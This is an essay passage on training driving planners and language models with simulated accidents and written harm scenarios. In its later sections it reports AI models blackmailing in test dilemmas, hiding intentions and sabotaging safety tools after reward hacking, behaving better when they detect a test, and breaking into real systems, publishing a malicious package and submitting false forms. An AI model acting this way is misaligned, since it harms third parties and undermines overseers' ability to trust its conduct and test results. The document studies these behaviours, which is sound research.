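Training on fifty well-chosen accidents roughly halved both collision rates, but DiffusionDrive gained almost nothing from most of the other scenes. Which accidents it needed to rehearse depended on its own mistakes, and the attacks against it mostly involved vehicles cutting in. On ordinary recorded drives, neither planner's collision rate rose, and their planned paths stayed almost as close to the human drivers' as before.

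Theocharous and colleagues had mixed results with 100 generated scenes. SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, but another planner, UniAD, improved only from 66.7% to 65.2%. (SparseDrive's starting rate differs from the one in the table, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable.) UniAD learned to copy the escapes well, and its error three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0 on generated scenes held back from training. But when it had to keep choosing as the scene unfolded, it still crashed nearly as often as before, and slightly more often in frontal and side encounters.

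The SparseDrive result has two weaknesses. The extra training also included 100 ordinary drives, and the researchers trained no comparison model on those drives alone. They kept the version from the second of five rounds because later versions did worse in interactive driving. If they used NeuroNCAP itself to make that choice, the improvement is somewhat exaggerated.

*World Engine* (2026) compares generated accidents with real recordings. Its developers ran a planner on recorded drives to find where it would crash or leave the road, rebuilt those scenes in 3D, and used a second model to vary how the other traffic behaved. The planner then practised in these scenes by reinforcement learning. They tested it on dangerous scenes rebuilt from separate recordings, and it passed if it drove for four seconds without crashing or leaving the road.

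| Further training | Dangerous scenes passed | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Ordinary recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Recordings of rare, dangerous scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Fixed replays of generated scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive scenes without the traffic model | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Interactive scenes with the traffic model | 88.9% | 47.7 |

The full method cut failures from 26.3% to 11.1%, while further reinforcement learning on the recorded dangers alone made no real difference. This is good evidence that a planner can learn something from generated variations that it does not learn from the recordings alone. But training and testing used the same kind of simulator, which may have improved the planner's results.

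Most of this training teaches systems to handle only known harms in new arrangements, the second degree of novelty. *World Engine* acknowledges that its method can't discover a type of danger missing from the recordings. Planners may also specialise in one generator's accidents. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that planners tended to have the fewest collisions in scenes from the generator that trained them. Those trained on a narrow range of attacks lost more of their advantage in other scenes, much like the pilots who had practised predictable engine failures.

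A car may need to learn to recognise unusual objects before it can learn to avoid them. *M4World* (2026) describes a detector trained on 50,000 real clips that spotted only 1% of trucks carrying trees. Adding 500 generated clips of such trucks improved this substantially without making the detector much worse at recognising ordinary objects. The study did not test whether a car using the improved detector would avoid the trucks.

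### Learning to brake too much

In Seyam and colleagues' training data, generated attacks made up about 13.6% of the samples, more than 400 times the share of safety-critical moments in real driving. This overrepresentation need not cause over-avoidance, because the planner learns a response to each situation rather than one average value for a whole route. But the planner may still treat ordinary situations as dangerous and brake unnecessarily.

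In *World Engine*, planners trained on fixed replays passed far more of the dangerous scenes than the original planner, but their progress score fell by 30% and they did worse on ordinary driving. Although slowing down is sometimes the right response to danger, much of their extra caution seems to have been unnecessary, because planners trained with the full method passed slightly more scenes than they did and made about as much progress as the original planner.

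NeuroNCAP could easily miss such a problem. When Seyam and colleagues taught DiffusionDrive to brake as hard as possible in every scripted attack, it crashed in 33.1% of tests, compared with 30.8% when it learned a tailored escape. Stopping usually works when there is only one attacker and no other traffic, but on a real road another driver might be close behind.

In Theocharous and colleagues' study, the gap between SparseDrive's planned position three seconds ahead and the human driver's also grew from 0.95 to 1.62 metres on ordinary recorded drives. This could reflect needless swerving or braking, or a different but equally safe path. To find out, researchers would need to count how often the car brakes or swerves when nothing is in its way.

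### From simulation to real machines

*World Engine* also applied its method to Huawei's driving system, which had already trained on more than 80,000 hours of recordings. After the extra training, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5%, and those with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%, in simulations running on the car's own computer. Collisions also fell in nearly 11,000 ordinary scenes.

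In a later road test of about 200 km in Shanghai, the safety driver had to intervene once with the original system and never with the retrained one. This is almost no evidence of an improvement, because a system that needs one intervention per 200 km on average would still complete about 37% of such trips without an intervention.

Skills learned in simulation can transfer to real robots too. In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a four-legged robot's controller entirely in simulation, and the real robot then walked through mud, snow and thick vegetation that the simulation had not included. There is less evidence of such transfer from learned world models. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a driving policy that was trained on rollouts generated by a world model and then ran on a small wheeled robot. This shows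 that a policy trained this way can run on a real robot, but not that generated accidents made it safer. A direct test would be to train two copies of a robot's controller, only one of them with simulated accidents, and count the real falls or collisions of each.

### What crash records can show

By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and billions more in simulation. In 2025, researchers at the company reported that over the first 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. This record can show that the whole system is safer than human drivers on those roads, but not how much generated accidents contributed, because the cars also have lidar, detailed maps, remote staff and extensive ordinary training. Waymo also announced its new world model only after the cars had driven the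 miles in that study.

A company could isolate the effect by randomly assigning two versions of its software to its fleet, identical except that only one had trained on generated accidents. If the cars crashed as often as the average American driver, each version would need roughly 190 million miles of driving for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in crashes, and safer cars would need even more. Near misses and hard braking are common enough to show a difference sooner, although a car that brakes less often isn't necessarily safer.

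## Language models trained on written scenarios of harm

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude, can rehearse an accident from a written description, whereas a driving system needs generated images or vehicle positions. Many language models now work as agents that send email, run code and fill in web forms, so they can do real harm with a few lines of text.

Developers use text as a substitute for experience in several ways. They write dilemmas in which doing harm is tempting, then train the model on good responses. They also write stories and documents about how AI systems behave and train the model on the text itself. Finally, they build simulated tool environments in which the model issues commands, software or another language model generates the results, and a grader scores the model's conduct.

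### How a written disaster changes a model

A language model learns from text by predicting each next word, then adjusting itself so that the word that really came next becomes more probable. In reinforcement learning it produces its own actions, and the adjustment depends on the score:

change ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log P(action)

P(action) is the probability the model gives to an action, and ∇ log P(action) is the adjustment that would make the action more probable. R is the score and b is the average score. A harmful action that scores below average becomes less probable.

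Training on text amounts to setting the bracket to 1 for every word. If an AI in a story deletes a hospital's backups, training makes that sentence more probable after similar openings, even if the story presents the deletion as a disaster. In Sutton's Dyna, by contrast, an imagined injury always lowers the value of the action that caused it. The story may still teach the model that deleting backups ends badly, but what the model does depends on which character it imitates.

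### Examples with and without reasons

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that models from several developers sometimes did seriously wrong things in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, an AI agent learns from a company's email that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which the agent could use as blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away.

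The main measure averaged results from three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, keeping only responses in which the model behaved well. For a second version, they generated responses with added instructions, for example to oppose deception and admit uncertainty, then removed the instructions before training. The model also behaved well in these responses, but it explained more of the ethics.

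In a third set of training texts, a user faced a dilemma and asked the AI for advice, so the AI had no harmful action to take itself. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values Claude should have.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (millions of tokens, or word pieces) | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
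| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with fuller reasons | 30 | about 3% |
| More scenarios with fuller reasons | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 3 | 19% |

The results in the second and third rows differ strikingly, even though the model did the right thing in every training example in both. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut every set to 8,000 examples.

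It is less certain that the explanations caused the improvement. The added instructions also changed which values the responses expressed, and the final rewrite may have improved the advice in other ways. A cleaner experiment would train a second model on the best responses with only the explanations removed.

The evidence is clearer that training on scenarios like the tests transfers poorly. It reduced misconduct in the tests but not in a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. Similarly, Landman's pilots who had repeatedly practiced the same predictable failures did worst when the failure changed.

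Blackmail was hardly a new harm to these models, though. Before choosing it, one model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail". The training seems to have taught the model to avoid a harm it could already identify, so these results reach the third degree of novelty at most. They don't show that a model can learn to avoid a kind of harm that is absent from its training text.

Other problems remain despite progress on the blackmail tests. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes simulated deployments in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf.

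### Stories about good and bad AI

Kutasov's group also tried stories unrelated to blackmail. They had a language model write fiction in which an AI followed Claude's constitution, then trained a model on it before the usual conversational training. About 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misconduct in the tests. In another experiment, a larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

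Many of the stories narrated a character's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emotional content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which matters because developers do a lot of it after this stage.

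Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained models from scratch so that they could choose what text about AI went into each one's training data. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens. For two of them, roughly 1% of the training text was generated documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

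The researchers then gave each model short dilemmas with two possible actions, one harmful but useful to an AI with goals of its own. They had written documents to match 2,671 of these dilemmas and held back another 1,503. The table shows how often each model picked the harmful action.

| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
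| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about good conduct | 9% | 6% |

Each question in the first column had about 2,800 matching documents, so the model may have scored 9% partly because it had read the answers. The fall from 40% to 6% on held-out questions is better evidence. Those questions still had the same format and came from the same question-writing model, so they were new questions but not really new kinds of situation. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the other option, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasons from that of examples.

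Tice and colleagues then put all the models through the same post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about good conduct chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the initial training gave most of the benefit. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points, and in the model trained on the documents throughout, scores on two of the seven fell by 11 points.

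Picking one of two written options is very different from acting as an agent, and these models were too weak for a realistic test of agent behavior. The researchers also had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so they don't know how much the results would vary by chance.

### Can describing a catastrophe teach a model to cause one?

If training makes the words of a story more probable, training on thousands of stories about murderous computers might make a model more likely to act like one. Anthropic finds a milder version of this idea somewhat plausible. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Kutasov's group think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the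 way fiction usually does. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The best evidence that stories of evil machines could make models more harmful is in the second row of Tice's table. Filtering out most discussion of AI made models less likely to pick the harmful action, even on held-out questions. But the filter flagged about 9% of the web text, including a lot of neutral writing about AI, so removing the stories may not have caused the improvement.

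Adding bad examples had surprisingly little effect. The rate of harmful choices rose from 45% to 51% on questions with matching documents, where chance would give 50%, and didn't rise on the others. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples chose harmful actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text, possibly because post-training can correct a tendency more easily once it is visible. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the damage survived post-training.

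In many of the good documents, the AI considers the harmful option and turns it down. Models trained on these documents did far better than the model trained on almost no text about AI. As with imagined shocks, how the scenario ends seems to matter more than whether the harm appears in it. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues noticed that training on well-behaved responses reduced misconduct more when the prompts told the model to stop at nothing to reach its goals.

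Training a model to practise misconduct looks more dangerous than training it on text about misconduct. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant handing over insecure code without a warning. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, saying for example that AI should enslave people. The same code did not have this effect when the requests in the training examples explained that it was for a security class, so the meaning of the act mattered. Tice's group found that training a model on text about good conduct beforehand did not protect it from this kind of damage.

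IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a related experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025, using real programming exercises from Claude's development. The model first read documents explaining how to cheat in such exercises, but other misconduct appeared when it began to cheat and receive rewards for it. It hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. A simulated catastrophe is therefore risky training material if the grader can't tell a model that prevented the catastrophe from one that faked the evidence.

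### Simulated tools and simulated results

A simulated tool environment comes closest to the imagined rollouts of a world model, because the agent's actions have results. In 2023 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues built a test called ToolEmu, in which one language model simulates a bank, an email server or a door lock while another acts as the agent. If the agent pays the wrong person, the first model's output shows that the money has gone. They chose risky test cases, and even the safest agent they tested caused a failure in about 24% of them. Human reviewers judged that about two thirds of the failures the test flagged could happen with real tools.

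Most of Claude's earlier safety training had consisted of plain conversations in which a user asked for something harmful. Kutasov and colleagues found that when they added descriptions of tools and more elaborate instructions to the same conversations, performance on the misconduct tests improved slightly faster. This was probably because the model trained on harmful requests in more varied settings. The improvement can't have come from seeing the results of its actions, because the model never needed the tools.

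None of these studies compared agents that saw the simulated damage with agents that only read that the action was wrong. Such a comparison would show whether agents learn anything from seeing the damage itself. For example, after deleting a simulated database, one group could receive messages from the people who had lost their records, while the other received only a low score.

### Predicting consequences before acting

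A language agent can also use text to look ahead. In 2024 Yu Gu and colleagues described WebDreamer, an agent for websites that uses a language model to predict the result of each possible click. It scores these written predictions and takes the most promising step. On one set of web tasks, it completed about a third more than the same model did without predictions. Looking ahead is attractive on real websites because an agent often can't undo a purchase or unsend a message.

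Looking ahead is planning rather than learning, because it changes the current choice but not the model. To turn it into learning, a developer would have to train the model on the choices it made after looking ahead, and then test it without that step.

The predictions also have to be right. In another 2024 study, Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues found that the leading models of the time were poor at predicting what a web page would show after a given action. They trained a separate model on recorded browsing to make these predictions, which helped the agent choose better actions. Models have improved a lot since then, but an agent can still be wrong about what a button will do. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports a test in which Claude had to fill in online forms and stop before the last step. Several times, it submitted the form because it expected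 another page asking for confirmation.

### Behaving well because it is a test

Written scenarios often look contrived, and a model that notices this may behave differently. In Anthropic's original blackmail study, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the engineer in the scenario in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

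A gap this large makes test scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model blackmails half the time when it believes a scenario is real and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes 20% of the scenarios as fake, its overall rate is 41%. If a new version recognizes 95% of them, the rate falls to about 7%, even though the model behaves the same way as before in scenarios it believes are real.

Later models recognise many of these scenarios as tests. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when someone was evaluating it. In documentation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to give full results from the blackmail tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, and the company did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

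Lynch's figures show only a correlation, but OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found evidence of a causal effect in 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason from written principles against deception, and its rate of covert misbehaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test that were not used in training. When they altered the model's reasoning so that less of it was about being tested, the model misbehaved more. Some of the fall may therefore have come from the model becoming better at detecting tests.

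Training on 10,000 scenarios like the test raises the same doubt, since it could easily teach a model what the test looks like. The doubt applies less to the advice conversations and the stories, which don't resemble the blackmail scenario. Kutasov's group also used models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published that scenario, so the models can't have learned to recognise it from published accounts.

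### Causing harm because it might be a test

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because someone had set up the environment wrongly.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install their software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a password stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. It had judged beforehand that publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", according to The Decoder, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It took the date, 2026, as evidence of this.

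Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation looks at least partly like an excuse for finishing the task. Anthropic at first largely attributed its behavior to confusion, then reran the model from points in the middle of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the preceding events, were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system.

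The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly identified it as a complete replica. It stopped attacking after correcting this error, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. Adding clues that the attack was unauthorised made the model much less likely to proceed. A lesson about permission would have helped that model more than one about telling tests from reality.

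Even an honest belief that the situation is probably a test would not justify these actions. Suppose attacking a real company does 200 times as much harm as finishing the exercise does good. The agent should go ahead only if the chance that the company is real is below 0.5%. Suppose also that 999 out of every 1,000 such situations are simulated, and the agent sees evidence 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The chance that the company is real is then about 2%, four times the threshold.

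Heavy use of simulated disasters could make this problem worse by teaching a model that disasters are usually simulated. There is little sign of this so far. Anthropic found no single cause of the problem in Mythos 5's training, and this kind of biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning. Adding more training environments aimed at good conduct made the reasoning less common. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident and similar tasks, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. All three models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rates may differ on the real internet.

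A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. The company rated these cases much less severe than the break-ins and said they had minimal effect.

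Confusion between tests and reality may have contributed to one incident. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a task that had it make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). It landed on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted an invented sighting. According to Novaknown, Anthropic said Claude seemed to be producing example content. That suggests the model treated a real form as part of an exercise, but it doesn't show that the model thought the website was fake. Anthropic mainly blames persistence, a tendency to keep pushing until the task is finished.

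The other cases fit the idea less well. An agent can get around a fee or a limit without mistaking what is real, and Claude submitted forms too early because it guessed wrong about the next page. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department after practice versions of the site failed to load. If so, the agents may have mistaken the real site for a practice version, but Anthropic's published explanations don't confirm this.

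Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling its blackmail tests. Those scenarios contain nothing like a police tip form, so it isn't surprising that the training failed to prevent the false tip. To test whether training on advice and reasons would have prevented it, Anthropic could give the same random-website task, on copies of the sites, to models that differ only in that training.
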